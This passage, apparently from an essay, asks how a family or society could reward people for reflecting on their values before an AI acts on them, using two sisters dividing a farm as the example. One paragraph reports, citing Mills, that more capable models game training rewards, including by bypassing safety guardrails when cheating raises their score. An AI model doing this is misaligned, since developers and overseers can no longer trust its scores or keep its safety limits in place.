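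A cap would work better. If only the first 40 hours earned weight and costs stayed the same, both sisters would find it worthwhile to do all 40. Their weights would be equal, and together they would spend $1,600, or 10% of the prize. This assumes that Bea can find 40 hours at $30 each. If she can't find them at any price, Ann still gets more weight.

The model counts every hour of reflection as a loss, although reflection may help both sisters and lead to better plans for the pigs. It also assumes that extra weight is equally valuable to a sister however much she already has. That fits the case where the sisters disagree and both care most about the grazing land, but they have much less reason to compete if they want the same things or can trade across issues.

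### Tests that the same AI can pass

The contest also assumes that someone can measure reflection. Any real rule would need a test, and an AI that helps people reflect could also help them pass it.

Logged hours are the easiest to fake. Ann could leave a conversation open overnight, or have an AI agent write her side of it. The family could require her to respond at random moments, but an agent could respond for her.

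A quiz about the farm and the main moral arguments would be harder to fake if Ann had to take it in a room without a computer. Her adviser could still drill her on the likely questions, and she might learn the answers without asking herself whether she agreed with them.

The family could instead ask each sister to state the other's position well enough that the other would accept it as her own. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this an *ideological Turing test*. It seems the most useful of these tests, because even someone who crams for it has to learn what the other person thinks. But tools like CONSIDER already construct opposing sets of values, so Ann could memorise a good summary of Bea's position. She could also describe that position accurately without taking it seriously, as a lawyer can with the other side's case.

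These tests could add to the advantage of having a better AI, which would help Ann both to reflect and to prove that she had. Developers have a similar problem when they train models with rewards. Mills explains that more capable systems get better at gaming those rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating raises their score. Someone who asked a strong model to maximize her reflection score might get a lot of help that had nothing to do with reflecting.

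A long conversation with a human examiner, without devices, would be the hardest test to game. This is practical for a family that can find an examiner both sisters trust. Testing millions of people this way would be very expensive, and the examiners' own ideas about good reflection would influence the marks.

Rewards could also distort what people say about their views. If the family took a change of mind as a sign of reflection, Ann could claim at first to want only livestock, then pretend to come round to the mixed plan she had preferred all along. If they gave credit for a view that survived questioning, she would have a reason to hide her doubts. Bea would find it hard to detect either pretence, because she can't see what Ann thought before.

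Even someone who reflects honestly may stop before settling a question. Under a 40-hour cap, Ann might finish her last session just after hearing a strong objection to her new view of woodland. Without a cap, she would stop when another hour would add too little weight to her values, whether or not she had settled the question. She might also avoid topics that could weaken her position in the talks, such as how much of the farm's income Bea needs.

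### Whether people need a reward to reflect

Without a reward, many people might not reflect. Bea would give up her evenings, while everyone who shared the AI would benefit from her better judgement, so she has some reason to leave the thinking to others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people were more willing to take part in discussions if they were interested in politics or enjoyed thinking hard. A process with no reward would probably attract mostly those people, so a group that wants to hear from everyone may have to offer one.

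It could act on Bea's new values in place of her old ones, at the same weight, instead of giving her more weight for reflecting. That already gives her a reason to find out what she wants, and a right to reopen old deals would strengthen it. She would gain nothing by pretending to have reflected, though she might still exaggerate how much she cared about an issue.

Extra weight would also give individuals in a large population little incentive to reflect. If a million people with equal costs competed in the same contest, someone who valued complete control at $16,000 would spend less than two cents' worth of time on it. But two governments sharing an AI would be in a position much like the sisters', with far more at stake. Each could press its citizens to complete as many hours of certified reflection as possible, whether or not the citizens benefited.

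Money is a more promising reward because the group can pay people for taking part without asking what they concluded. Some would turn up for the fee and think very little, but they wouldn't gain influence over anyone else. The payment should reflect what taking part costs each person. In the contest example, a flat fee of $400 would cover Ann's 40 hours but leave Bea $800 short, so paying for Bea's childcare directly would be better.
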